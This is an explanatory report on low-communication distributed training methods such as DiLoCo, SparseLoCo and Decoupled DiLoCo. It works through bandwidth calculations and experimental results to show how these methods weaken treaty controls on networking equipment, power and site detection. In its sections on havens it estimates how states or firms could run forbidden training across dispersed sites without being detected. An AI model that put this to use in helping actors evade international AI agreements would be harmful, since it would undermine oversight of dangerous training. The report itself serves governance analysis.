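# Low-communication distributed training and controls on AI networking and power

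## Why large training runs normally sit on one site, and what controls rely on that

Training a large AI model means repeatedly adjusting billions of numerical weights until the model predicts its training data well. This takes thousands of specialised chips weeks or months, and the chips must exchange data throughout. Developers have therefore normally put the chips in one building or on one campus, connected by links far faster than the public internet. Low-communication training methods let groups of chips exchange much less data, so a single run can be spread across distant sites.

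The difference matters to anyone trying to limit AI training by treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), drafts one such treaty. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would forbid training runs above a set size, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations), and would keep AI chips away from countries outside the coalition. Such a coalition will eventually face a country that refuses to join, or that joins and cheats. Several of its tools for dealing with that country work only if a large run needs a large, tightly connected site. Whether a run needs such a site depends on what the chips send one another, and how often.

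### One training step

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the network traffic that training produces, divides a training step into four phases. In the forward pass, the model takes in text and predicts each next token. The backward pass computes the gradient, which has one number for each weight, showing how the error would change if that weight moved slightly. Memory limits how much text a chip can handle at once, so a chip usually works through several mini-batches and adds up their gradients. Finally, an optimiser uses the total to shift every weight a little. One step of a large run typically covers between one million and ten million tokens.

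When many chips share that text, each ends up with a gradient computed from its own portion. The chips must average these gradients before the update, or their copies of the model would drift apart. The usual operation is an all-reduce, which combines everyone's numbers and returns the result to everyone. In the common ring version, each chip passes slices of its gradient to a neighbour until all of them hold the full average. With p chips and a gradient of M bytes, each chip sends

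2 × (p − 1)/p × M bytes,

which is close to 2M whether the ring has ten chips or ten thousand. Adding chips barely changes what each one sends. Enlarging the model does, because the gradient has as many entries as the model has weights.

How long the exchange takes depends on the link's bandwidth, which is the amount of data it carries per second, and its latency, which is the delay before a message starts to arrive. Bandwidth matters most for one very large message, and latency matters most for a long series of small ones, because the delay recurs with each message. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, puts the standard connection in a modern data centre at 400 gigabits per second (Gbps) or more, and assumes 100 megabits per second (Mbps) and a delay of 100 milliseconds for the consumer internet. The data centre connection therefore has at least 4,000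 times the bandwidth.

### Three ways to divide the work

Large models do not fit on one chip. *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, written at Google DeepMind in 2025, estimates that training with a standard optimiser takes ten bytes of memory per weight. At that rate, a chip with 96 gigabytes could hold at most about 9 billion weights, and a model of 671 billion weights would need some 70 such chips just to store one working copy.

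Engineers divide the job in three ways, usually in combination. In data parallelism, each chip or group of chips holds a full copy of the model (a replica) and processes a different share of the text. Pipeline parallelism splits the model into consecutive blocks of layers, and each chip runs one block and passes the intermediate results to the next chip. Tensor parallelism splits every layer, so several chips compute parts of the same multiplication.

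Avesani and colleagues calculate the traffic for a small 12-layer model with 128 million weights, split across eight chips. The table gives their figures, and its last column scales them to one update on 524,288 tokens, which is 16 of their mini-batches.

| Method | What the chips send | How often | Data exchanged per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | The gradient, 256 MB | Once per update | 256 MB |
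| Pipeline parallelism | Intermediate results, 50 MB in each direction | Once per mini-batch, between neighbouring stages | 1.6 GB at each boundary |
| Tensor parallelism | Intermediate results, 50 MB | Four times per layer in every mini-batch | 39 GB |

Tensor parallelism is the hardest kind of parallelism to run across distant sites. During the forward pass, the chips must exchange data every 1.5 milliseconds, and they cannot start the next calculation until the exchange finishes. If each of the 48 exchanges in a mini-batch took an extra 100 milliseconds, the chips would wait nearly five seconds for every tenth of a second of work, even with unlimited bandwidth.

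Pipeline parallelism involves less traffic, and only between adjacent stages. Its messages are still large, since the size of each is the product of the number of sequences, their length, the model's width and the bytes per value. *An Efficient, Reliable and Observable Collective Communication Library* (2025) reports that a single transfer quickly exceeds 32 MB for modern large models. Each stage also sits idle while it waits for data from the adjacent stage. Smaller mini-batches and careful scheduling reduce this idle time.

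Data parallelism tolerates slow connections better than the other methods because chips exchange gradients only once per update and can send the gradients of some layers while still computing others. But the gradients are large. The small model's gradient takes 256 MB, and at the same two bytes per weight, the gradient of a 671-billion-weight model takes about 1.3 terabytes.

Real systems nest the three according to the links they have. Tensor parallelism stays inside a server or another group of chips with very fast links, pipeline stages run between nearby servers, and data parallelism covers the longest distances. A pod is a group of chips with links fast enough to work as one machine, and a replica occupies one or more pods. How To Scale Your Model finds that joining several pods of Google's own chips over a slower data-centre network is fairly easy with data parallelism alone, as long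 as each pod processes at least 71,000 tokens per step. This minimum exists because computing time grows with the number of tokens a pod handles, whereas the gradient stays the same size, so a pod that processes enough tokens between exchanges can tolerate a slower link. Low-communication methods raise the ratio of computing to communication much further.

### Why the internet looks hopeless for ordinary training

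Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) contains a calculation that shows how badly ordinary data parallelism fares on a home connection. It takes DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of 63 million, which makes about 235,000 updates. Now let each participant upload at 60 Mbps, a typical consumer speed, and use 32 bits for each number in the gradient. The data has to go out and come back, so one update takes

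2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 Mbps ≈ 8 days,

and 235,000 updates take roughly 5,000 years. That is communication time only. Running the sum the other way, Epoch AI finds that a model small enough to synchronise within ten minutes would have only some 600 million weights.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) gives a less extreme hypothetical example, in which chips compute for 4 seconds and then spend 60 seconds synchronising. They do useful work 6.25% of the time. If synchronisation took one second, as in a fast data centre, the figure would be 80%.

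The 5,000-year figure is calculated correctly, but it assumes that replicas use a home connection, synchronise after every step and send every number at full precision. An enforcer should not accept these assumptions too readily. A government or a large company can lease or lay optical fibre, and at 400 Gbps the same formula gives 107 seconds per update and about 290 days in total. That is still slow, which is why data centres do not depend on any single link. In a large pod, thousands of network ports work at once, each carrying a slice of the gradient. The other two assumptions can also be relaxed. DiLoCo, a method published in 2023, lets each replica take many steps alone before it synchronises, and related methods compress what the replicas send.

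### Distributed and decentralised training

Writers on AI policy often use "distributed" and "decentralised" as synonyms, but Kryś and colleagues argue for keeping them apart. In their usage, distributed training runs across physically distant pools of chips under one coordinating body, while decentralised training uses chips that a community contributes, with no central coordinator. Epoch AI applies "decentralized" to both, so readers need to check which kind each of its conclusions covers. Its 5,000-year calculation, for example, concerns people pooling machines over the internet and has little bearing on a company with private fibre between its campuses.

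Companies and decentralised projects also have different motives for distributing a run. Companies do it mainly because few sites can get enough electricity. Kryś and colleagues report that by 2025 the largest runs drew well over 100 megawatts, roughly the supply of 80,000 households, and that projections for 2030 reached 5 gigawatts or more. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres and Google did the same with Gemini 1.5, though neither has said how far apart they were. Frontier developers were therefore already moving away from single-site training for reasons unrelated to evasion. Decentralised projects have more political aims, such as open access to AI and a counterweight to the largest firms. One such project, by the start-up Prime Intellect, trained the 10-billion-weight INTELLECT-1 on chips on different continents over ordinary internet connections.

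A distributed run has a coordinator, whom an enforcer can identify, sanction or cut off. A fully decentralised run would have no coordinator, although Kryś and colleagues say that no training project had reached that point by mid-2025. Forbidden training on a large scale is more likely to be distributed than decentralised, because whoever pays for the chips will want control of the model. Decentralised runs are still useful evidence of how slow a connection training can tolerate.

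### Havens

A haven is a country that stays outside an AI agreement, or breaks it, and hosts training that the agreement forbids. The MIRI Technical Governance Team discusses this problem in a November 2025 post, *Would ASI development in non-party states undermine a nonproliferation agreement?* (ASI is artificial superintelligence). The team worries that a single reckless project outside the coalition could cancel out the restraint of everyone inside. Its answer relies mainly on control of the chip supply. A handful of firms in a few countries make the advanced chips, so a coalition that included those countries could refuse to supply a haven, whose existing chips would then wear out and become outdated. What a haven could do with the chips it already has, or manages to smuggle in, depends a good deal on who is doing the training.

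A state may train a model itself. The MIRI team expects that a government might race to build superintelligence if it thought it could succeed before others could intervene. Such a government controls its own land, power grid and telephone network, and can keep foreign inspectors out. It can also run fibre between its sites, so consumer internet speeds are the wrong benchmark for it. It is vulnerable mainly through the equipment it has to import.

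A firm may train under the protection of a state, which may do no more than choose not to investigate. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) warns that AI developers and the companies that rent out computing power could move to jurisdictions with less scrutiny. The MIRI post adds that firms outside the coalition stand to make enormous profits and would not bear the losses from a catastrophe. Such a firm probably buys power and network capacity as other customers do, and it has suppliers, banks and staff abroad whom the coalition can reach.

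A group may also spread its sites over several countries, some of which may be members of the agreement. The MIRI team discusses a version of this in which members secretly move research to places nobody monitors. No site has to be large, and no single government sees the whole operation. The drawbacks for the group are that its traffic crosses borders on lines other people own, and that ordinary police can reach at least some of its sites. This arrangement depends most heavily on low-communication methods, because the group cannot count on building a private network between its sites.

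### Three controls and the assumption they share

If the coalition cannot remove the chips from a haven, it can still try to make them useless for a large training run. Three controls are meant to do this.

A government can withhold the networking equipment (switches, network cards and optical parts) that lets many chips work as one machine. Regulators have used network speed to identify serious clusters before. According to Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the reporting rule in the 2023 US executive order on AI covered clusters that combined high computing power with networking above 100 Gbps.

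One way to restrict power to any large campus is to refuse to sell the turbines and transformers that a site of 100 megawatts or more needs.

It can also watch for large sites, and apply pressure or take stronger action when it finds one. Rahman considers frontier-scale data centres impossible to hide from satellites and from anyone monitoring the grid, because they use so much land and electricity. Ansari adds that infrared imaging can detect their waste heat. A power reading alone cannot distinguish AI training from other computing, such as a climate simulation, and Ansari found no published study of how often power-based detection raises a false alarm. Power-based detection also depends on the scale of the training run. Ansari cites about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day for training BLOOM, an earlier language model, which is an average of 150 kilowatts. The largest runs of 2025 drew several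 hundred times as much.

All three controls depend on large models being trained in one tightly connected place. Rahman says that proposals for governing AI through computing power often rely on large, detectable clusters. Epoch AI similarly says that many monitoring schemes need training over the internet to remain far behind the frontier. This dependence is easy to overlook in the case of detection. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) lists unauthorised data centres and unauthorised training runs as separate things an enforcer must be able to find. Finding the data centres is a good substitute for finding the runs only while large runs require large data centres.

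If large training runs depend less on a single site, some controls weaken more than others. Controls on chip supply weaken least because, as Kryś and colleagues stress, low-communication training changes how a developer can arrange computing power but does not reduce the amount needed. A ban on networking equipment covers two kinds of link that now have to be judged separately. With DiLoCo, the links between replicas can be slow, but chips that share the work of a single layer still need very fast connections. Power limits and the search for large sites weaken more because both depend on the size of a campus, and a developer who can split a run has some choice over how large each campus needs to be.

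## Calculating how much data the sites must exchange

The bandwidth a distributed run needs between sites depends mainly on how often the replicas synchronise and how much they send each time. For a model with 100 billion weights, ordinary training would need about 160 Gbps. Synchronising once every 100 steps and compressing each update 100-fold would cut that to 16 Mbps, which many home connections can carry. These two methods have separate histories, and each reduces the model's quality in its own way.

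### From local SGD to DiLoCo

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) trains a model step by step with the simplest kind of optimiser. In local SGD, each machine takes several of these steps on its own copy of the model before the machines average their weights. If they average after every step, the method is identical to ordinary data-parallel training.

Engineers used schemes of this kind for years without a proof that averaging made training any faster. Stich (2018), in *Local SGD Converges Fast and Communicates Little*, supplied one, but only for convex problems, where the error surface has a single valley. With K machines, T steps and b examples per step, the machines can take on the order of √(T/(K × b)) steps between synchronisations, and each gradient still improves the model as much as in ordinary training. The replicas move apart while they work alone, but the proof shows that their typical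 distance from their common average grows at most in proportion to the step size and to H, the number of inner steps. As long as that distance stays small, averaging the replicas does nearly as much good as averaging gradients at every step. Training a language model is not a convex problem, so only experiments could show how large H can be for language models.

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) ran those experiments at Google DeepMind and reported them in *DiLoCo*. DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training, changes local SGD in two ways. Each replica trains with AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models, and a second "outer" optimiser sets how far the shared model moves after each synchronisation.

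### One round of DiLoCo

Let θ(t) be the shared weights after round t, and R the number of replicas. A round goes as follows.

1. Each replica r copies the shared weights, so that θ_r = θ(t−1).
2. Each replica takes H inner steps on its own share of the training text and sends nothing.
3. Each replica subtracts its new weights from the ones it started with. The difference is its pseudo-gradient: Δ_r = θ(t−1) − θ_r.
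4. The replicas exchange their pseudo-gradients and average them: Δ = (Δ_1 + … + Δ_R) ÷ R.
5. The outer optimiser updates a running total, m(t) = β × m(t−1) + Δ, and then the shared weights, θ(t) = θ(t−1) − α × (Δ + β × m(t)).
6. The next round starts from θ(t).

Only the fourth step uses the link between sites. The pseudo-gradient has one number per weight, as a gradient does, so each synchronisation transfers as much data as one in ordinary training. Total traffic is lower because the sites synchronise only once every H steps. AdamW also keeps running averages for every weight, but these stay with the replica.

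The running total m in the fifth step is the momentum, in a form called Nesterov momentum. Without it (α = 1 and β = 0), the new shared model would be the average of the replicas. DiLoCo uses α = 0.7 and β = 0.9. Compared with plain averaging, these values move a weight seven times as far per round if it moves the same way in every round, and about as far if it moves up and down in alternate rounds. A run with a large H has few outer steps, so it gains a lot from taking longer ones wherever the direction is steady.

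Douillard and colleagues chose Nesterov momentum because it worked best in their tests, where plain averaging and Adam, another common optimiser, both did poorly. They hypothesised that Nesterov's correction suits updates spanning hundreds of steps. Later work supports the choice. In *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025), Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues trained a model of 512 million weights to a final loss (prediction error) of 2.76 with outer momentum and 2.87 without it. In *Understanding Outer Optimizers in Local SGD* (2025), Khaled, Kale and colleagues proved that on convex problems, Nesterov momentum in the outer step reduces the error that drift leaves after a given number of synchronisations.

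### The first experiment and its replication

The main DiLoCo experiment used a model of 150 million weights, small even by 2023 standards. Douillard and colleagues first trained it conventionally for 24,000 steps, then trained eight replicas for another 64,000 steps with H = 500, so the replicas synchronised only 128 times. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of words the model is choosing between at each point, so lower is better. DiLoCo reached 15.02, compared with 15.30 for data parallelism using the same compute and data but 500 times as much communication.

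That comparison slightly favors DiLoCo. When the team spent the same compute on eight times as many ordinary sequential updates, perplexity fell to 14.72, although the run took eight times as long. The results for H were more encouraging for sites with slow links, since raising H from 50 to 1,000 worsened perplexity by only 2.9%.

In *OpenDiLoCo*, Jaghouar, Ong and Hagemann (2024) repeated the experiment at Prime Intellect and released their code. Their version of the 150-million-weight model finished at 13.73, against 13.68 for data parallelism. It caught up with data parallelism only at the end of 88,000 steps, whereas the original had caught up by about step 64,000. Jaghouar and colleagues suggest that the original had an advantage because it started with a partly trained model. In a run half as long, eight replicas did significantly worse than data parallelism, and four would have been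 more efficient.

The replication did worse again on a larger model, with 1.1 billion weights and four replicas. Data parallelism reached a perplexity of 10.52, while DiLoCo reached 10.76 with H = 125 and 11.14 with H = 500. The batches in this test were four times larger, so with H = 500 each replica read four times as much text between synchronisations as in the smaller experiment. A value of H that works in one run may therefore be too high for another, and the loss also changes with the size of the model and the number of replicas.

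Jaghouar and colleagues also trained the larger model on machines in Canada, Finland and two US states, connected by links of 127 to 935 Mbps. The replicas trained independently for about 67 minutes at a time. Synchronising them then took five minutes, or 6.9% of the training time.

### Making each update smaller

A larger H makes updates less frequent, and compression makes each update smaller, either by storing every number in fewer bits (quantisation) or by sending only some of the numbers (sparsification).

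Quantisation can reduce the data that sites exchange with little harm to the model. Jaghouar and colleagues went from 32 bits per value to 16 with no noticeable harm, and Google DeepMind later went down to 4. Sarfi and colleagues found the same final loss, 2.70, with 2-bit values as with 32-bit ones, but the loss jumped to 4.79 at 1 bit.

Sparsification is harder. The usual approach, top-k, sends only the k largest entries in each block of the update. Used alone, it would throw away every small change, including changes that point the same way round after round. Error feedback prevents this by having each replica keep a record, e, of what it has not yet sent. In each round the replica

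- adds the new pseudo-gradient to a slightly faded copy of the record: e ← 0.95 × e + Δ_r;
- sends the largest entries of e, in quantised form;
- subtracts what it sent from e and keeps the rest.

A change too small to send in one round builds up until it is large enough.

Adding top-k to DiLoCo without other changes makes the model worse, even with error feedback. Sarfi and colleagues suspect that the outer momentum keeps pushing in the directions of the few large entries it receives. Their method, SparseLoCo, drops the outer momentum and relies on the record of unsent changes, which is also a fading sum of past updates and has much the same effect. The table shows their results for the model of 512 million weights with eight replicas. Each total is the size of one update multiplied by the number of synchronisations.

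| Method | Size of one update | Synchronisations | Total per replica | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.02 GB | 2,445 | 2,500 GB | 2.69 |
| DeMo (compression at every step) | 10 MB | 2,445 | 24 GB | 2.83 |
| DiLoCo, H = 15, 8-bit values | 512 MB | 163 | 84 GB | 2.76 |
| SparseLoCo, H = 15, 3% of entries | 17 MB | 163 | 2.8 GB | 2.70 |

SparseLoCo nearly matched ordinary training with about 890 times less traffic, although this was a small model and H was low.

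The compression ratio of a sparse update depends on the number format it is compared with, and it should count the position of each entry as well as its value. In a block of 4,096 entries, a position takes 12 bits and a value takes 2. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) used SparseLoCo to train a model of 72 billion weights over the internet, with H = 30. Each replica sent 64 entries per block, or 64 × 14 ÷ 4,096 = 0.22 bits per weight. The paper reports a compression ratio of more than 146, which is correct against 32-bit numbers, but the ratio against 16-bit numbers is 73.

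Raising H also limits how much the data can be compressed. At H = 15, Sarfi and colleagues got their best result by sending 3% of the entries. At H = 100, the best choice was 25%, with a loss of 2.82, and sending only 1.6% raised the loss to 3.02. This makes sense because more weights have changed substantially after 100 steps than after 15. Even with perfect coding of the positions, sending a quarter of the entries takes about 1.3 bits per weight, a compression ratio of only 12 relative to 16-bit numbers. An estimate that combines the highest H from one experiment with the highest compression from another may therefore understate how much data the sites must exchange.

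### Sending the model in parts while training continues

In plain DiLoCo, the link sits idle for hundreds of steps, then carries the whole model while the chips wait. Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025), in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, spread out this burst by dividing the model into fragments of three layers and synchronising them in turn. With two fragments and H = 100, for example, the first is sent at steps 100 and 200 and the second at steps 150 and 250. Each fragment is still synchronised every 100 steps, so the total traffic stays the same, but the peak falls by a factor of eight for a model with 24 layers.

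Their second change removes most of the waiting by letting a replica continue training after it sends a fragment. When the averaged fragment arrives some steps later, the replica blends it with its own newer version. Delays of up to ten steps raised the loss by less than 0.2% in their tests, but they recommend no more than five. Their third change is to send 4-bit values.

Douillard and colleagues simulated how much bandwidth each version would need to keep the chips computing 95% of the time. They assumed a model with 100 billion weights, steps of 4.9 seconds and H = 100. Each row of the table adds one change to the row above.

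| Version | What the change lowers | Bandwidth needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data parallelism | – | 391 Gbps |
| DiLoCo | Total traffic, but not the peak | 49 Gbps |
| Model sent in parts | Peak traffic, but not the total | 11 Gbps |
| Training continues during the transfer | Waiting time, but not the total | 5.2 Gbps |
| 4-bit values | Total and peak traffic | 1.1 Gbps |

DiLoCo alone cuts total traffic 100-fold but the required bandwidth only eightfold, because the chips cannot train while the sites exchange data. Sending the model in parts and continuing to train during the transfer close most of this gap without reducing total traffic further.

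The team also trained a real model of 1 billion weights on 250 billion tokens, using only two replicas. The full method and data parallelism both reached a loss of 2.45, but the full method exchanged 11 terabytes instead of 4,418. The changes also seem to depend on one another. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) describes tests that used the same overlap but sent the whole 1.5-billion-weight model at once. Training broke down after about 900 steps with one group of settings and about 500 with another.

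### The bandwidth formula

If training continues during the transfer, an update only has to arrive before the next one is due. The bandwidth needed in one direction is then

(parameters × bits per parameter) ÷ (compression ratio × H × seconds per step),

where the parameters are the model's weights. Take 100 billion parameters, 16 bits each and 10 seconds per step. Ordinary training has H = 1 and no compression, so it needs 1,600 billion bits every 10 seconds, or 160 Gbps. With H = 100 and 100-fold compression, a replica sends 16 billion bits (2 gigabytes) every 1,000 seconds, or 16 Mbps. The same two settings would reduce the 5,000 years that Epoch AI calculated for training DeepSeek-V3 over a home connection to about six months of communication.

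The formula gives the minimum bandwidth. For the simulated model above, this is 0.8 Gbps with 4-bit values, compared with 1.1 Gbps in the simulation. The sites need much more than the minimum if their chips stop work during each transfer. A link with only the minimum bandwidth would then take as long to send an update as the chips took to compute it, leaving the chips idle half the time. To keep them busy for a share u of the time, the link must be u ÷ (1 − u) times faster, which is 19 times for 95%. For OpenDiLoCo's intercontinental run, for example, the formula gives 4.3 Mbps, but synchronising took 6.9% of the time even though the slowest link had almost 30 times that bandwidth.

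The formula counts a single copy of the update, but the actual traffic depends on how the replicas combine their updates. In a large ring, each replica sends and receives almost two copies. With SparseLoCo, the replicas pick different entries, so their updates do not add up to one message of the same size. In the Covenant run, each participant downloaded every other participant's update separately. With 20 replicas doing this, the 16 Mbps example would still need 16 Mbps for uploads but 304 Mbps for downloads. According to Rahman, average download speeds in April 2026 were 310 Mbps in the United States and 207 Mbps in China.

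Latency hardly matters, because a delay of 100 milliseconds is one ten-thousandth of the 1,000 seconds between updates. The formula leaves out the training text, which adds a little traffic. A million tokens per step, at four bytes each, would take about 3 Mbps. Sites can download the text in advance, as the Covenant participants did.

### Which inputs matter most

The next table changes the 16 Mbps example one input at a time, except in the last row.

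| Change | Bandwidth |
|---|---|
| None | 16 Mbps |
| H = 500 | 3.2 Mbps |
| H = 30 | 53 Mbps |
| Compression ratio of 4 (4-bit values only) | 400 Mbps |
| 30 seconds per step | 5.3 Mbps |
| 5 seconds per step | 32 Mbps |
| 1 trillion parameters | 160 Mbps |
| H = 30 and a compression ratio of 73, as in Covenant-72B | 73 Mbps |

Doubling any input doubles or halves the result, so the inputs with the widest range matter most. Experiments have used values of H from 1 to 2,000 and compression ratios from 1 to more than 180 relative to 16-bit numbers. Both are software settings that an enforcer cannot see from outside and a developer can change mid-run. Damage to the model limits how far a developer can raise them. In the SparseLoCo tests by Sarfi and colleagues with H = 15, increasing the compression ratio from about 60 to about 187 raised the final loss from 2.70 to 2.79. The last row is the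 safest guide to what developers can already do, because one large run used both settings together. Its result is more than four times the headline figure but still modest.

Model size matters less than the table suggests, because a larger model also takes longer to compute. Training takes about 6 FLOP per weight for each token, so the time per step is 6 × parameters × tokens per step ÷ the replica's speed in FLOP per second. Putting this into the formula gives

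(bits per parameter × speed) ÷ (6 × tokens per step × compression ratio × H),

and the number of parameters has dropped out. If a replica keeps the same chips and the same batch, a model ten times larger needs no more bandwidth. It sends ten times as much data, ten times less often. More chips at the same batch size do raise the requirement, because each step finishes sooner. The 10-second step in the example would suit a replica with about 150 H100 chips, if they ran at 40% of their rated speed and handled a million tokens per step.

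Mixture-of-experts models are an exception because they use only some of their weights for each token, while the replicas must synchronise all of them. DeepSeek-V3 uses about 35 billion of its 671 billion weights at a time, by Douillard and colleagues' count, so it has roughly 19 times as much data to send for each unit of computing as a model that uses every weight. Even so, in their simulation a 4 Gbps link kept the chips busy almost all the time, whereas ordinary training needed about 1,000 Gbps.

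## Allowing for sites that are slow, unlike each other or too small to hold the model

The bandwidth formula assumes that all replicas finish their inner steps together, that no site drops out and that each site can hold a full copy of the model. A haven that relies on smuggled, ageing or borrowed chips may meet none of these conditions. In plain DiLoCo, every replica waits for the slowest one at each synchronisation, and a single failure can halt the run. Methods exist for each of these problems, but developers have tested some far more thoroughly than others.

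### Training without waiting for the slowest replica

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind let each replica train continuously at its own speed, without waiting for the others. A separate program called the synchroniser holds the shared model and runs on ordinary processors, which are more reliable than AI chips. The team splits the model into 24 fragments and sets H to 24, so one fragment is due for synchronisation at every step. Each fragment is synchronised as follows.

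1. Each replica reports how many steps it has taken, and how many tokens it has read, since it last received that fragment.
2. The synchroniser waits until a minimum number of replicas, the quorum, have reported. Most of the tests used a quorum of one.
3. It allows a short "grace window" for other replicas to report as well.
4. It collects the fragment from the replicas that reported, averages their changes and applies the outer optimiser.
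5. It sends out the new fragment, and each replica replaces its own version and carries on.

The grace window adds no training time, because it only uses slack in the schedule. Replicas are due to receive the new fragment two steps later, so the slack is two steps minus the time needed to reach the quorum and transfer the data. The synchroniser leaves out any replica that misses the window. When the new fragment reaches that replica, it overwrites what the replica had learned in that part of the model, which wastes some computing.

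Replicas that have done more work count for more in the average. Each one gets the weight

tokens × (tokens ÷ steps).

If one replica takes 24 steps of a million tokens each while a slower one takes 12, the faster one counts twice as much. If the slower one processes only half a million tokens per step, the faster one counts eight times as much, because the formula gives extra weight to large batches, which produce less noisy updates.

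Another problem is that plain averaging shrinks the updates. The team found that updates from different replicas point in almost unrelated directions, so the average of eight is only about a third as long as each of them. The synchroniser therefore averages lengths and directions separately for most of the model. With 16 replicas, this raised the average score from 52.7 to 54.5 on text benchmarks and from 28.2 to 33.6 on image benchmarks.

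A replica that has been offline for a long time must copy the current weights and the optimiser's running averages from another replica before it resumes training. This transfer is about three times the size of the model, and the other replicas keep training while it happens. Frequent failures therefore add traffic that the bandwidth formula doesn't include.

### What Google DeepMind tested and what it simulated

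The announcement by Douillard (2026), *Decoupled DiLoCo*, gives four main results, two of them from simulations.

| Result | Decoupled DiLoCo | Data parallelism | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth needed across eight data centres | 0.84 Gbps | 198 Gbps | Simulation |
| Useful training time under heavy failures | 88% | 27% | Simulation |
| Average benchmark accuracy | 64.1% | 64.4% | Real training |
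| Speed of a 12-billion-weight run over four US regions | About the same as in one data centre | More than 20 times slower | Real training |

The bandwidth figures are for a model of 5 billion weights that takes one second per step, with the chips busy 95% of the time. The lower figure, 0.84 Gbps, also assumes 4-bit updates. With 16-bit updates it rises to 3.3 Gbps, so the method itself cuts bandwidth by a factor of 60 and compression cuts it by another factor of four. The bandwidth formula gives 0.83 Gbps for the same inputs and about 17 Gbps for a model of 100 billion weights with one-second steps, so the 0.84 Gbps figure doesn't apply to larger models unless their steps take longer.

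In these experiments, compressing from 16 bits to 4 raised the loss by 0.09%, but compressing to 2 bits raised it by 32%. Sarfi and colleagues had managed 2 bits using a record of unsent changes, which Decoupled DiLoCo does not keep.

The figures for useful training time assume 1.2 million chips that each fail once a year on average, which means a failure somewhere every 26 seconds. The 27% is for a version of data parallelism that stops completely at every failure. A better version, which drops the failed chips and continues with the rest, reaches 58%. At 150,000 chips, the smallest number in the simulation, Decoupled DiLoCo reaches 98%, the better version of data parallelism 88% and the basic one 72%. A haven would probably have closer to 150,000 chips than 1.2 million, so it would gain much less from Decoupled DiLoCo than the figures for 1.2 million suggest. It would gain more if its chips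 were unreliable, because 150,000 chips that each failed eight times a year would have as many failures in total as the 1.2 million.

For the accuracy comparison, the team trained models on roughly a thousand real chips and removed capacity on a simulated schedule of failures. A model of 5 billion weights, trained with Decoupled DiLoCo on a trillion tokens with eight replicas and the heaviest failures, averaged 69.8 on text and 58.6 on images. Data parallelism without failures averaged 70.1 and 58.7. In shorter runs without failures, with models of 2, 5 and 9 billion weights, the two methods again had similar text scores, but Decoupled DiLoCo scored 0.8 to 2.1 points lower on images at every size.

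The 12-billion-weight run had eight replicas: three in the West, two in the South, two on the Great Plains and one in the Midwest. The links between them carried 2 to 5 Gbps, which Douillard considers achievable with the existing internet connections between data centres. Douillard, Rush and colleagues call the comparison with data parallelism somewhat contrived, since anyone planning a large run would arrange more bandwidth in advance. The comparison with a single data centre matters more to an enforcer, because spreading the replicas over a continent barely slowed them down, even without a special network.

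### Mixing different chips

Decoupled DiLoCo also lets each replica use a different kind of chip. Douillard, Rush and colleagues tested this with two generations of Google's chips, four replicas on each. The slowest replica was 18% behind the fastest, and the team added 10% of artificial variation. They trained a model of 2 billion weights under three rules for when to synchronise.

| Rule | Useful training time | Text score | Image score |
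|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for all eight replicas | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| Proceed with one | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
| Proceed with one, after a grace window | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

Proceeding with a single replica kept every chip busy but made the model much worse. The grace window restored nearly all of the lost quality because it let most replicas contribute to each update.

This mixture was mild, because both kinds of chip came from one company, used the same software and ran at similar speeds. A haven might have to combine Nvidia chips with Chinese ones. In *Beyond A Single AI Cluster*, a survey of the field, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) report that most methods assume chips of one architecture, and warn that the software frameworks may not make full use of a mixture. The difficulty is greatest inside a replica, where chips exchange data constantly. A haven could reduce it by using one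 type of chip in each replica, since replicas exchange only weights and progress reports with each other.

Some sites may have spare chips or power only at certain hours. To imitate a daily cycle, Douillard, Rush and colleagues ran four permanent replicas and added up to twelve temporary ones. With all twelve, Decoupled DiLoCo finished in 62% of the time the four permanent replicas would have taken alone, using the same total compute. Data parallelism took 80%, because it lost time whenever replicas joined and because it had to send gradients over unreserved links.

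### Gossip instead of a central synchroniser

Every site in Decoupled DiLoCo must be able to reach the synchroniser, but gossip methods don't need one. Each replica averages its weights with only one or a few others at a time, so changes take several rounds to spread through the group.

Suppose four replicas hold the values 0, 4, 8 and 12 for one weight. If they average in pairs, they hold 2, 2, 10 and 10. If each then averages with a member of the other pair, all four hold 6, the true average. Stopping after the first round would halve the traffic but leave the replicas with different models. If a partner fails, the group loses only one exchange and the remaining replicas can continue.

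*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* adds this idea to DiLoCo by splitting each synchronisation in two. The replicas do part of the averaging while they train, then pause for a further exchange that brings them closer together. Doing more of the averaging during training keeps the chips busier, while doing more during the pause keeps training more stable. In tests over slow links with models of up to about a billion weights, the chips spent much less time idle than with DiLoCo, and the models learned about as well. This is weaker evidence than Google DeepMind has for Decoupled DiLoCo, but gossip could help a large group with limited download speeds. In the earlier example of 20 replicas exchanging sparse updates, each replica had to download 19 updates per round, whereas with pairwise gossip it would download one.

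### Models too large for one site

The methods described so far require each site or small group of sites to hold a full replica of the model. About 70 large chips can hold a working copy of DeepSeek-V3, so a haven with a few hundred at each site could meet this requirement and use DiLoCo. Training requires splitting the model between sites when each has only a handful of chips, as in volunteer networks.

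The practical way to split it is pipeline parallelism, with one stage at each site. Raising H does not reduce this traffic, because the intermediate results (activations) for every token have to cross every boundary between sites. The bandwidth needed in each direction is

(width × bits per value × site's speed) ÷ (6 × weights held at the site),

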